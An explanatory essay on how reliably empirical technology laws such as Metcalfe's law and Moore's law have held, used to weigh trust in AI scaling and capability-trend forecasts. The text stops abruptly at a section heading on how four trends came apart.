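# How often empirical technology laws break, and what that means for trusting AI scaling laws

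## What a technology law is and what counts as breaking one

An empirical technology law is a simple formula fitted to past data on a technology and used to predict beyond those data. Nothing proves that it must hold. The best known is Moore's law, that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The chip industry planned around it for decades. Researchers have since fitted similar formulas to AI, and companies and governments have begun to plan around those too.

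To help governments prepare, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, gives AI models hacking tasks, sorts the tasks by how long a human expert would need, and fits a curve to the length of task that the best models can complete alone. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the estimate had dropped to 4.7 months, and two later models performed well above even that faster trend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than a hundred experts wrote for policymakers, projected a seven-month doubling in the length of software tasks out to 2030, when AI would complete tasks that take people days. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, called for compulsory outside testing of the largest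 models and a government power to block their release. He argued partly that another year or two of the present trend would probably bring "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Each of these plans extrapolates from a trend in past data. People have done the same for aircraft, chips, solar panels and telephone networks, so we can check how often those trends continued and what happened when they did not.

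### Straight lines on logarithmic axes

Most technology laws have one of two shapes. In an exponential trend, a quantity multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. If it starts at A and doubles every T years, then after t years

y = A · 2^(t/T), which gives log y = log A + (t/T) · log 2.

An exponential trend is therefore a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, where each step up multiplies the value by ten rather than adding ten. The slope of the line gives the growth rate.

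A power law relates two quantities by y = a · x^b, so that log y = log a + b · log x. Its graph is a straight line with slope b when both axes are logarithmic. Doubling x always multiplies y by 2^b, whatever the starting value. With b = −0.32, each doubling of x reduces y to 80 percent of its previous value. Halving y then takes nearly nine times as much x, and halving it again takes about 76 times the original amount. Equal steps along the line therefore require larger and larger increases in x.

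Logarithmic axes also make a fit look better than it is. On an axis covering six powers of ten, a point that misses the line by a factor of two sits only 5 percent of the graph's height away from it. Few readers would notice that gap, even if it meant a buyer paid twice the predicted price.

The usual way to forecast a technology, called trend extrapolation, is to fit a curve to past data and extend it. *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (Tsai, Berleant and colleagues, 2023), a review of the method, notes that its success depends on choosing a suitable curve. Past data are often not enough to determine which curve is suitable. Suppose two quantities both start at 1. One doubles every year without limit, while the other follows an S-curve (or sigmoid), which grows exponentially at first and then levels off, in this case at 1,000.

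| Year | Endless doubling | S-curve with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 16 | 15.8 |
| 5 | 32 | 31.0 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 506 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 970 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 999 |

To tell the two curves apart in year 5, an analyst would have to detect a 3 percent difference, which is smaller than the error in many measurements of technology. The curves differ by a factor of 2 in year 10 and by a factor of 1,000 in year 20.

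The logistic equation behind the S-curve in the table, dy/dt = k · (1 − y/L) · y, shows why. Here k is the growth rate and L is the ceiling. While y is small compared with L, the term in brackets is almost exactly 1, so growth is almost purely exponential. Early data therefore determine k but contain almost no information about L. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example, a family of curves that grow exponentially until y reaches half its ceiling. Below that level, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even an infinite number of perfect measurements could not distinguish them.

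A forecaster who assumes a ceiling to be safe can also be wrong. Sandberg and colleagues found that S-curves fitted too early tend to put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, too close to the present. Their example is the long history of "peak oil" forecasts. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Production kept rising, and forecasters kept predicting an imminent peak.

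Researchers have already fitted two different curves to the same AI data. The research non-profit METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. METR had fitted an exponential to these horizons, with a doubling every seven months since 2019 and an R² of 0.98, where 1 would be a perfect fit. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in METR's data. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential, and its inflection point fell on 6 June 2025, already in the past. The comparison was biased towards the S-curve because Ge and colleagues had fitted it to the horizons themselves, while METR had fitted its line to their logarithms. Ge and colleagues wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecast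 was, not to offer the S-curve as a forecast, and they wrote that data alone could rule out neither curve.

A logistic curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. Horizons stood at about an hour in March 2025, so this curve implied a ceiling of a few hours. By November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the best public models at up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The S-curve had failed in the way Sandberg and colleagues describe. The exponential with a seven-month doubling time was also too low, since it rises from one hour in March 2025 to only about seven hours in November 2026. Ge and colleagues were right that the exponential forecast was fragile, but they expected it to be too high.

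A law's fit to the data used to build it is therefore weak evidence that the law will hold. A better test is the hindcast, in which a researcher fits the law only to data up to some past date, forecasts from there, and compares the forecast with what happened. Few studies do this. Tsai and colleagues read 327 articles on technology forecasting in full and found only 25 that described their methods and data clearly and checked their forecasts against data held back from the fit.

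### Laws of time and laws of input

Technology laws also differ in the variable they use to predict improvement. Calendar laws, such as Moore's law, relate improvement to time. Input laws relate it to something people use or produce. For example, Wright's law relates a product's cost to the total number of units ever made, and neural scaling laws relate an AI model's prediction error to the resources used to train it.

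*Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010) notes that an exponential fall in cost over time and a power-law fall with cumulative production are not necessarily incompatible. If cumulative production grows exponentially, x = x₀ · e^(gt), then the power law y = a · x^b becomes y = a · x₀^b · e^(bgt), which is an exponential in time. For example, suppose cost falls 20 percent with each doubling of cumulative production, and cumulative production doubles every two years. Someone who tracks cost only against time will see it fall 20 percent every two years and may well call that a law.

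If the market then cools and production takes four years to double, the calendar law breaks, although the input law still holds. Conversely, when each unit of input starts to yield less, a burst of extra spending can keep the calendar trend straight for years and hide the input law's failure. As long as inputs grow steadily, past data do little to distinguish the two laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both kinds of law on the same technologies and found that their forecast errors nearly always had the same sign and a similar size, though Wright's law was slightly more accurate.

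An input law also needs a unit for whatever is improving, and in AI people often omit it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *Three Observations* (2025) that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". Amodei describes scaling laws as predicting "an exponential increase in general cognitive capabilities with increasing computing power". Altman's curve flattens as resources grow while Amodei's steepens, so both can be true only if they measure ability on different scales, which neither man specifies.

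### Four kinds of break

A break, as the word is used here, is a lasting departure from a fitted law, upward or downward. It can take four forms.

A technology law can break when its slope changes. Gordon Moore changed the slope of his own law in 1975, when he lengthened the doubling time from one year to two. Progress can also jump suddenly, then resume at the old rate from a new level. Improvement can end, as it nearly did for the clock speed of computer processors in the early 2000s, when faster chips began to produce more heat than designers could remove. Or the formula may have been wrong from the start, in which case later data reveal an old error rather than a change in the technology. Critics say this about Metcalfe's law, which holds that the value of a network grows with the square of its number of users.

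The difference between a jump and a change of slope matters for planning. With AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, a one-off fourfold jump brings every later milestone forward by 9.4 months. If the doubling time halves instead, the measured task length after two years is 34 times what the old line gave, and the gap keeps widening. The two look the same at first. When two models overshot its line in 2026, AISI wrote that it could not yet tell an "isolated break" from a new and faster trend.

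A forecast can miss even when the law behind it has not broken. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat a falling cost as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost moves by a fixed average amount plus a random shock, and the effect of each shock is permanent. Actual costs therefore tend to stray further from the forecast line over time, even if the underlying process never changes. A departure from the line is evidence of a break only if it is larger than these accumulated shocks would normally produce.

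Any of the four can also go unnoticed if people quietly change what the law is about. Moore's law began as a count of components on a chip. People later attached the name to chip speed, with a doubling time of 18 months, and to the performance of whole computers. In the research literature it now often means any exponential fall in cost, at whatever rate fits the technology, which is the sense Farmer and Lafond use. This general definition is useful because it lets researchers compare very different technologies, but a law whose measure and rate can both change is hard to break. People can disagree about whether Moore's law still holds while agreeing on every fact about chips.

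The number of broken technology laws depends on what counts as a break. On a strict reading, Moore's law broke in 1975, when Moore revised the slope he had proposed ten years earlier. If only an end to improvement counts, the law broke decades later or hasn't broken at all. A "failure rate" for technology laws therefore means little unless readers know which kinds of break it includes and whether the definition stayed fixed.

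### Basic terms for AI

A language model is a program that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, usually a word or part of a word. It uses a neural network, which passes the input through layers of calculations with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights.

Developers train such a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in an enormous body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights after its mistakes. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model attempts tasks, and the training process rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The judgement of which outputs are good may come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming,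 from an automatic check of whether the answer is right.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that all this takes. By 2025 the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26.

Pretraining loss is a model's average error in predicting the next piece of unseen text, measured before the later stages of training. Researchers calculate it by taking the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to each piece that actually came next, then averaging over a long text. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30, so lower is better. Some papers give perplexity instead, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 2.30 is a perplexity of 10, the same uncertainty as a choice among ten equally likely continuations.

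A neural scaling law is a fitted formula for how pretraining loss falls as the model, its training data or its training compute grows. It is an input law and covers only pretraining. Since early 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI capabilities have improved increasingly through later stages of training and extra computing at the time of use. Capabilities can therefore improve faster or stall while the scaling law holds exactly.

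## Network value: Metcalfe's law and its rivals

Under Metcalfe's law, a network with twice as many members is worth four times as much. It is an input law and a power law with an exponent of 2. Unlike most technology laws, it started as a sales argument rather than from data, and more than thirty years passed before anyone fitted it to figures from a real network. By then investors, regulators and a US vice president had relied on or cited it.

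### From a sales slide to a law

Robert Metcalfe invented Ethernet, a way of wiring nearby computers together, and founded 3Com to sell the equipment. According to *Increasing Returns*, a chapter of Kevin Kelly's book on the "new economy", Metcalfe got the idea for his law after repeatedly failing to make small networks work. In *Metcalfe's Law Recurses Down the Long Tail of Social Networks*, Metcalfe (2006) recalled using a slide in about 1980 to persuade early customers to try larger networks.

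The argument compares a network's cost with its value. Each machine needs its own network card, so connecting N machines costs C·N, where C is the cost per connection. Each machine can communicate with all the others, so the value is roughly A·N², where A is the value per connection. Cost and value are equal when N = C/A, which Metcalfe called the critical mass. If A is $100, a network needs 50 machines to pay for itself at 3Com's 1980 price of $5,000 a card, and 10 at the 1982 price of $1,000.

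This advice holds for any exponent above 1, although the square gave Metcalfe the simplest curve to draw. If value grows as such a power of N while cost grows in proportion to N, a large enough network will pay for itself.

The writer George Gilder named the law in *Forbes* in September 1993. He wrote of connecting n machines, "whether computers, phones or even cars". In later retellings, n became the number of users, which is a different quantity because one person may own several machines and an office may share one.

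During the internet boom of the late 1990s, the law seemed to justify running at a loss. If costs rise in line with users while value rises with their square, a company that keeps growing should eventually become profitable. *Metcalfe's Law*, a page on the writer Gwern's website, describes this as the argument that made the law famous. Vice President Al Gore cited the law in a speech at MIT. Metcalfe later admitted that he had helped inflate the bubble by promoting the law, and said he was not sorry.

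It is less clear how many investors used the formula. *On the Value of a Social Network* (2008) describes n² as a common way to estimate a network's market value until the crash of 2001. Brad Templeton, commenting on a paper that attacked the law, wanted one example of a network that somebody had valued that way. He argued that refuting the formula was uninteresting if nobody had invested on the basis of it.

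Metcalfe conceded in 2006 that his law had "never been evaluated numerically, certainly not by me", and said this was because words like "connected" and "value" are hard to quantify.

### Four ways to count

The rival laws all come from counting something in the network. One assumes that the things counted differ in value, while the rest assume they are all worth the same.

The oldest of these laws, Sarnoff's law, is named after the broadcasting executive David Sarnoff and, according to *Revisiting Network Value* (2023), dates from the 1940s. Viewers of a television station receive programmes but do not communicate with each other. Each new viewer therefore adds the same amount of value, so the network's total value is proportional to the number of viewers, n.

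Under Metcalfe's law, a network's value is proportional to the number of possible links between pairs of members. Each of n members can connect to n − 1 others, and dividing by two to avoid counting each pair twice gives n(n − 1)/2 links. Ten members have 45 possible links and twenty have 190. For large n the formula is close to n²/2, so value grows roughly as the square of the number of members.

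David Reed, a computer scientist, proposed counting groups instead, since people online form clubs, teams and discussion lists. Each member can be in or out of a given group, so a network of n members has 2^n possible groups. Leaving out the empty group and the n groups of one person gives 2^n − n − 1. Ten members can form 1,013 groups and twenty can form 1,048,555. Under this formula, each new member roughly doubles the value of the entire network, which is hard to believe of any real network. *Revisiting Network Value* also objects that the number of possible groups soon exceeds what people can keep track of.

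Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly (2006), in *Metcalfe's Law is Wrong*, called Metcalfe's law one of the most "dangerously influential" ideas of the internet boom. Their main objection was to treating all links as equal, when most people care about a few contacts and hardly at all about most of the rest. They assumed instead that value follows Zipf's law, a pattern in which the second item in a ranking is worth half as much as the first, the third a third as much, and so on. A member's contacts are then worth

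1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(n − 1),

which for large n is close to the natural logarithm of n. In a network of 1,000 people, a member's 999 contacts are together worth only about 7.5 times as much as the best one. Multiplying by n members gives a total value proportional to n·ln n.

| Law | Value proportional to | Effect of growing from 1 million to 2 million members |
|---|---|---|
| Sarnoff | n | 2 times the value |
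| Briscoe, Odlyzko and Tilly | n·ln n | 2.1 times |
| Metcalfe | n² | 4 times |
| Reed | 2^n | a multiple with about 300,000 digits |

It is much more plausible to assume that links are unequal than to assume, as Metcalfe did, that they are equal. But the 1/k pattern is also an assumption, and the result depends on it. If the value of the k-th contact fell as 1/√k, total value would grow as n^1.5. If it fell as 1/k², each user's contacts would together never be worth more than 1.65 times the value of the first contact, and total value would grow almost in proportion to n, as in Sarnoff's law. Templeton also pointed out that the critics did not fit their own formula to a real network.

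Metcalfe made the same complaint and challenged the critics to produce real network sizes and values. But he also suggested that A, the value per connection, might fall once a network passed some size, because everyone gets too much email. That was a large concession, because if A falls in proportion to (ln N)/N, then A·N² grows as the critics' N·ln N. If A can vary with N in any way, the formula can match any data and predicts nothing. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Confronting the Limits of Networks* gives an example of a falling A: an average American's telephone would not become much more useful if everyone in China and India suddenly got one.

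### What happens when two networks merge

The critics had no valuations to compare, so they looked for indirect evidence in how networks behave. Odlyzko and Tilly had already applied n·log n to network interconnection in *A refutation of Metcalfe's Law and a better estimate* (2005). Briscoe and colleagues used the same reasoning to explain why large networks often refuse to connect freely with small ones.

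Suppose one network has 1,000,000 members and another has 10,000. If they connect, each member of the large network gains 10,000 possible contacts. Under Metcalfe's law, the large network therefore gains 1,000,000 × 10,000, or 10 billion units of value. Each member of the small network gains 1,000,000 contacts, so that network gains 10,000 × 1,000,000, also 10 billion. Since the gains are equal, neither network has an obvious reason to charge the other.

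Under n·ln n, the value to each member is the logarithm of the size of the network they can reach, which is now 1,010,000. The gains are

- large network: 1,000,000 × (ln 1,010,000 − ln 1,000,000) = 9,950 units
- small network: 10,000 × (ln 1,010,000 − ln 10,000) = 46,151 units

The small network gains about 4.6 times as much value as the large one. The small network's value rises by half, while the large network's rises by less than 0.1%. A large network might well demand payment or decide against it.

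The prediction matches some cases, but refusal to connect is weak evidence for n·ln n. A dominant network could also refuse under Metcalfe's law, because connecting would give a small competitor's customers access to everyone and remove their main reason to switch to the larger network. Refusing protects market share, whereas the formulas describe only the total value to members. The history is also mixed. Templeton noted that separate email networks had all merged into one, while instant messaging services had mostly stayed separate. Both are networks of people writing to each other, so the same formula should apply to both.

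### The first fits to data

In 2013 Metcalfe tested his law on Facebook's data from 2004 to 2013. He used monthly active users as the size of the network and annual revenue as its value, and found a good fit to n². *Tencent and Facebook Data Validate Metcalfe's Law* (Zhang, Liu and Xu, 2015) extended the test to the Chinese internet company Tencent and compared four laws. Metcalfe's had by far the smallest error for both companies.

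The economist Leo Van Hove thought that better service, as well as more users, might have raised revenue. *Metcalfe's Law and Network Quality* (Van Hove, 2016) therefore added the company's cost per user as a measure of quality and removed Tencent revenue unrelated to its social networks. With these changes, Metcalfe's law outperformed its rivals even more clearly.

The best-fitting formula changed with seven more years of Facebook data. Zhang and Xu (2023), in *Facebook and Tencent Data Fit a Cube Law Better than Metcalfe's Law*, refitted the formulas and added n³ and n⁴. The table gives each fit's typical error as a percentage of the range between the company's lowest and highest annual revenue.

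| Form | Facebook, 2004–2013 | Facebook, 2004–2020 | Tencent, 2003–2013 | Tencent, 2003–2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n | 9.6 | 14.8 | 12.9 | 16.9 |
| n·log n | 9.0 | 14.3 | 12.1 | 16.4 |
| n² | 2.7 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 10.9 |
| n³ | 6.5 | 2.6 | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| n⁴ | 10.3 | 6.8 | 12.7 | 7.7 |

Zhang and Xu published the fitted coefficients for each earlier end year, so the earlier fits can be tested against later revenue. In 2020 Facebook had 2.80 billion users and revenue of $86 billion. For that many users, the n² formula fitted up to 2013 gives $39 billion, which is 54 percent too low, and the n³ formula gives $98 billion, which is 14 percent too high. The n² formula had fitted better in 2013, with less than half the error of the n³ formula.

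A real forecaster in 2013 would have done worse, because they would also have had to predict the number of users. Zhang, Liu and Xu had fitted an S-curve to Facebook's growth that levelled off at 1.45 billion users. At that ceiling, the n² formula gives $10.6 billion, about an eighth of Facebook's 2020 revenue. When Zhang and Xu refitted the S-curve, Facebook's ceiling rose to 3.03 billion, while Tencent's fell from 2.61 billion to 2.18 billion.

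The best-fitting law varies by company. *Networks, Revenues and Enterprise Value* reports that n² fits Facebook best but Sarnoff's n fits Netflix, which makes sense because Netflix sends films to people who mostly never interact. For LinkedIn, Zhang and Xu found that n·log n fitted best in the earlier periods and n² in the later ones. Each period was only about four years long, and it is hard to distinguish two smooth rising curves with so few annual figures.

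### Users and time rise together

Facebook's shift from a square to a cube looks like an upward break in slope. Zhang and Xu suggest that in very large networks, subgroups of the kind Reed counted begin to add value beyond the individual links. A simpler possibility is that the exponent partly reflects the passage of time.

Revenue can grow as n² even when no user gains anything from the presence of the others. Suppose a company's users double every two years, and its revenue per user also doubles every two years, only because it gets better at selling advertisements. Revenue then quadruples each time the number of users doubles. If user growth later slows so that doubling takes four years, while revenue per user keeps rising as before, revenue grows eightfold with each doubling of users, which fits n³.

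From 2013 to 2020, Facebook's users grew 2.3-fold and its revenue 11-fold, which corresponds to an exponent of 2.9. Revenue per user rose from $8.97 in 2014 to $30.70 in 2020. Some of that rise may itself be a network effect, since advertisers pay more to reach a larger audience, but we can't tell how much from one company's annual totals. Tencent's users fell from 1.91 billion to 1.89 billion between 2018 and 2019, while its revenue rose from $45 billion to $54 billion. A formula in which value depends only on the number of users, n, and rises with it cannot produce that result.

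Van Hove's quality measure was meant to address this problem. When Zhang and Xu applied it to their longer series, the errors fell, but some coefficients for n, n·log n and n² were negative. Taken literally, a negative coefficient means that more users or better service reduces revenue.

Metcalfe's slide showed cost rising in proportion to n, so value would eventually overtake it. But Zhang, Liu and Xu found that costs at both companies grew as n², and in 2023 Zhang and Xu found that they grew as n³, the same as revenue. If cost and value grow as the same power of n, their ratio never changes and there is no critical mass to reach. The 2023 match between cost and revenue is partly a result of defining cost as revenue minus net profit, which tracks revenue whenever the profit margin is fairly steady. Still, it doesn't support the dot-com belief that growth alone would turn losses into profits.

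### Bitcoin

Cryptocurrencies seem to offer a better test, because the market sets a price every day. In *Are Bitcoin Bubbles Predictable?* (2018), Wheatley, Sornette and colleagues compared the total market value of all bitcoins with the number of active users on 2,782 days between July 2010 and February 2018. They estimated the exponent from the data instead of assuming it was 2, and got 1.69, with an R² of 0.95. An exponent of 2 fitted significantly worse. They took this as a sign that the network is sparse. In a network of a million users, an exponent of about 1⅔ would mean that each user is linked to some 10,000 others rather than to all of them.

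Wheatley and colleagues acknowledged several weaknesses in their fit. Two unrelated series that both trend upward often produce a high R². The thousands of daily values are far from independent, because prices stayed above or below the line for months during bubbles and crashes, so the exponent is much less certain than its standard error of 0.0076 suggests. Causation probably runs both ways, since a rising price attracts users. The study counted active addresses as users, and one person can have many addresses. The exponent also varied with the period chosen, and exceeded 2.5 for fits that began in 2016.

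They thought the law was useful as a rough check for bubbles but not for long-range forecasts. To forecast value they first had to forecast the number of users, so they fitted the same type of levelling-off curve from two starting dates, October 2010 and January 2012. The curves were similar within the data, but one levelled off at about 28 million users and the other at 939 billion, more than a hundred times the number of people on Earth.

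### A law whose outcome nobody measured

Metcalfe's claim was about a network's value to its users. Revenue is what the company collects, mostly from advertisers in Facebook's case, and market value reflects what investors expect. Neither has to match value to users, and researchers who choose different measures can reach different laws without contradicting each other. Measures of AI ability have a similar problem.

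Wang, Wang and Jiang (2023), in *Emergence of Metcalfe's Law*, noted that researchers had "validated" several conflicting laws. They tried to explain all of them using the amount of traffic a network carries. Their own fits to telephone data from Milan show how easily such conflicts arise. For outgoing calls on the same day, they fitted a straight line to a sample of 150 nodes and an n·log n curve to a sample of 20. They assumed that value is proportional to traffic, and called for a rigorous standard for measuring it.

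Surveys can measure value to users more directly. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (Aral, Benzell and colleagues, 2025) asked 19,923 American users of Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X how much they would need to be paid to give up a platform for a month. To encourage truthful answers, the researchers made some respondents real offers based on what they said, then checked that those who took the money had deactivated their accounts. The average amount required ranged from $78 a month for X to $101 for Facebook. That is over $1,200 a year for an American Facebook user, compared with the company's worldwide revenue of about $31 per user in 2020. American users bring in more revenue than the world average, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to make revenue a doubtful substitute for value.

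The same experiments support the critics' claim that some links are worth more than others. Respondents ranked eight of their connections, and they valued people they lived with far more than people they never met in person, especially on Facebook. Direct connections accounted for only 8.1 to 23.7 percent of a platform's value. The rest could come from the content or from the platform's overall size. Aral and colleagues did not test how value changes as a network grows, so their results cannot determine the exponent. Determining it would take similar measurements on networks of very different sizes, or on one network before and after a sudden change in size, such as a merger.

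Gwern argues that the Facebook and Tencent figures vindicate Metcalfe against Odlyzko and Tilly. Revenue at both companies did grow much faster than n·log n. The 2013 fit of n·log n to Facebook's revenue gives about $22 billion for 2020, when actual revenue was $86 billion. The n² forecast was also too low, but by less. However, these formulas were fitted to revenue in years when revenue per user was rising for several reasons, so the fits don't show whether the value to users grows as n·log n, n² or something else.

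The dispute therefore continues. *Exchange Rate Determination for Cryptocurrency Mergers* (2026), on how to set the terms when two cryptocurrencies combine, still lists n, n·log n, n² and a power between 1 and 2 as candidate laws for the value of a user network. For networks of the sizes in the merger example above, both sides gain equally under n², but the smaller gains 4.6 times as much as the larger under n·log n.

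## Transistor density: Moore's law and its revisions

Unlike Metcalfe's law, Moore's law started from measurements, though Gordon Moore had only five of them. In 1965, *Electronics* magazine asked Moore, who directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor, to forecast the next ten years of the components business. A chip, or integrated circuit, holds many components on one piece of silicon, mostly transistors, which act as tiny switches. At the time, chips cost more than the same circuits built from separate parts, and the military was the main buyer. Moore wanted to show that chips would become the cheapest way to make electronics.

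### Five points and a line

In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) argued that, at any given time, some number of components per chip minimizes the cost per component. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging more thinly, but beyond that number, defects ruin so many chips that the cost per component rises again. Moore put the number at 50 in 1965 and expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component. It had roughly doubled every year. His forecast of 65,000 components by 1975 comes from ten more doublings, from about 64 (2^6) to 2^16.

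Moore's graph did not name the devices behind its points. *Madeleine Moment Connects Moore's Law Artifacts* (Laws, 2019) works out what they probably were from a note in Moore's handwriting that a colleague had kept for 50 years. EEJournal's *Moore's Law and the Seven Devices* gives their component counts.

| Year | Device | Components |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | Single transistor | 1 |
| 1962 | Logic gate | 7 |
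| 1963 | Half shift register | 18 |
| 1964 | Flip-flop (stores one bit) | 34 |
| 1965 | Decimal counter | 58 |

The 1959 device is not a chip, and Fairchild was not yet selling the 1965 one. Still, a least-squares line fitted to the logarithms of these counts shows them doubling almost exactly once a year and reaching about 64,000 in 1975. The five points scatter enough that, even if the trend held, a 95 percent prediction range for 1975 would run from about 21,000 to 197,000.

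Moore (1995) reports in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law* that the most complex chip of 1975, a memory made by Intel, which he had since co-founded, had about 32,000 components. That was half the forecast, but it still required nine doublings in ten years. This was a very good result for a ten-year extrapolation from five points.

Some of the smoothness may come from the choice of chips. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, noticed that Moore's later graphs had no points between 1965 and 1968. Moore had explained that few products from those years came close to the possible limit, and Mollick inferred that the missing chips would have fallen below the line. But Laws found that Fairchild chips from 1966 and 1967, with 125 and about 264 components, sit almost exactly on it. Most products may have lagged behind, but some chips did reach the limit, and the law only ever described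 the most advanced ones.

### The 1975 revision

Ten years later Moore took his own trend apart. Yearly doubling since 1959 meant a 65,000-fold increase, and Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, split it into three factors:

- larger chips, about 20-fold
- finer lines, about 32-fold
- "device and circuit cleverness", mostly the removal of wasted space between components, about 100-fold

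Cleverness had contributed the most but had little left to add. Intel's newest memories were charge-coupled devices (CCDs), which pack their active parts side by side, and Moore thought that better packing could yield at most another fourfold increase. The other two factors showed no sign of slowing. Together they had given a 640-fold increase in 16 years, or a doubling every 1.7 years, which Moore rounded to two years.

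Moore's 1975 analysis implied that growth would slow immediately, but he forecast that yearly doubling would continue until about 1980 because Intel had larger charge-coupled device (CCD) memories in development. Intel dropped them after radiation from the packaging material was found to erase bits. Growth slowed at once, which left the forecast for 1980 four to six times too high. Over the next 20 years, growth stayed close to the line that the 1975 analysis implied, and Moore blamed his error on "too much information".

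Forecasters rarely predict a break in their own law before it happens. Moore did so by asking what caused the trend and finding that one cause was close to its limit. A curve fitted to component counts could not have shown this, because the counts were still doubling every year.

In the same speech, Moore described an exponential trend that later failed. He said the silicon wafers from which manufacturers cut chips had grown about as fast as the chips and could be expected to keep growing. A colleague later worked out that this implied a 57-inch wafer by 2000, but the largest wafers in use in the mid-2000s were about 12 inches across (Moore 2006, *Moore's Law at 40*). Wafer growth never became a named law, and a list of famous technology laws will leave out many other trends that broke early.

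### Eighteen months

In a 2003 talk, *No Exponential is Forever*, Moore attributed the popular version of his law, a doubling every 18 months, to his Intel colleague David House. House was estimating processor performance, which improved through faster switching as well as extra transistors. The version a forecaster uses matters because, over ten years, doubling every year gives 1,024-fold growth, doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold, and doubling every two years gives 32-fold.

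| Version | What doubles | Record |
|---|---|---|
| Every year (1965) | Components on the cheapest chip | About half the forecast in 1975 |
| Every year until about 1980, then every two years (1975) | Components on the most complex chip | Later slope about right, level four to six times too high |
| Every 18 months (House) | Processor performance | About every 20 months from 1971 to 2003 |
| Every two years (common modern form) | Transistors per chip, or per unit of area | Every 26 months per unit of area in memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s |

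Mollick calculated the 26-month figure from 43 memory chips. He argues that Moore's law is several laws that replaced one another. It began as a claim about the cheapest chip to make and became one about technical progress. In the late 1970s the industry judged the law by memory chips, and it later added processors, often measured by speed. In his 1975 paper, Moore said only that the new doubling time might be near two years, so people could apply the name "Moore's law" to whatever rate followed.

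Mollick is right that redefinition contributed a lot to the law's reputation for accuracy, but it cannot explain the growth itself. Chips went from dozens of components to hundreds of millions in 40 years, and every version in the table describes real exponential growth that lasted at least a decade.

### Why smaller transistors were once better in every way

Speed, power and cost improved along with density for about 30 years because of a relationship known as Dennard scaling. In 1974 Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, showed how to shrink a transistor by reducing its dimensions and its voltages in the same proportion. Suppose engineers divide both by k:

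1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the chip.
2. Its capacitance, the amount of charge it must move per volt in order to switch, falls to 1/k.
3. It switches k times as fast.
4. The energy of each switch is proportional to capacitance times voltage squared, so it falls to 1/k × 1/k² = 1/k³.
5. Power per unit of area is the number of transistors times their speed times the energy per switch, or k² × k × 1/k³ = 1.

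With k = 1.4, a chip of the same size holds twice as many transistors, runs 40 percent faster and gives off no more heat. It also costs about the same to make, because the price of processed silicon barely changed, so each transistor costs about half as much. Moore said that processed silicon had cost around a billion dollars an acre for as long as he had been in the business.

Step 4 depends on the voltage. If the voltage stays fixed, energy per switch falls only to 1/k, and power per unit of area rises by a factor of k², doubling with each generation. Even if designers also stop raising the clock speed, power per unit of area still rises by 40 percent per generation.

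Manufacturers followed the recipe only loosely. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) reports that supply voltage stayed at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s, while manufacturers limited power use by switching to a more efficient type of circuit. Voltage then fell in proportion to feature size until the 130-nanometre generation, at the start of the 2000s. Meanwhile, designers doubled clock speeds in each generation, faster than transistor speed increased, and power density rose about 30-fold.

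The supply voltage stopped falling because of the transistor's threshold, the voltage at which it turns on. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leak grows exponentially as the threshold falls. According to Horowitz and colleagues, lowering the threshold by about 80 millivolts multiplies the leak by ten. This sensitivity depends on temperature, and shrinking the transistor does not change it. Engineers therefore had to stop lowering the threshold, which limited how far they could lower the supply voltage, because a supply too close to the threshold makes the transistor slow. Dennard (2006) acknowledged that leakage had become a significant part of total power by the 90-nanometre generation, which used supplies of 1 to 1.2 volts.

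A second leak threatened density as well. An insulating layer separates the transistor's control electrode, the gate, from the silicon beneath. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) puts the layer's minimum practical thickness at about seven atoms, since current leaks through anything thinner. In 2007 manufacturers replaced this layer with a hafnium compound that could be thicker with the same electrical effect. An experimental version that Moore described had cut this leak more than a hundredfold. The new material let transistors keep shrinking but did not change the threshold, so density kept rising after clock speeds stopped increasing.

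### Four trends come apart

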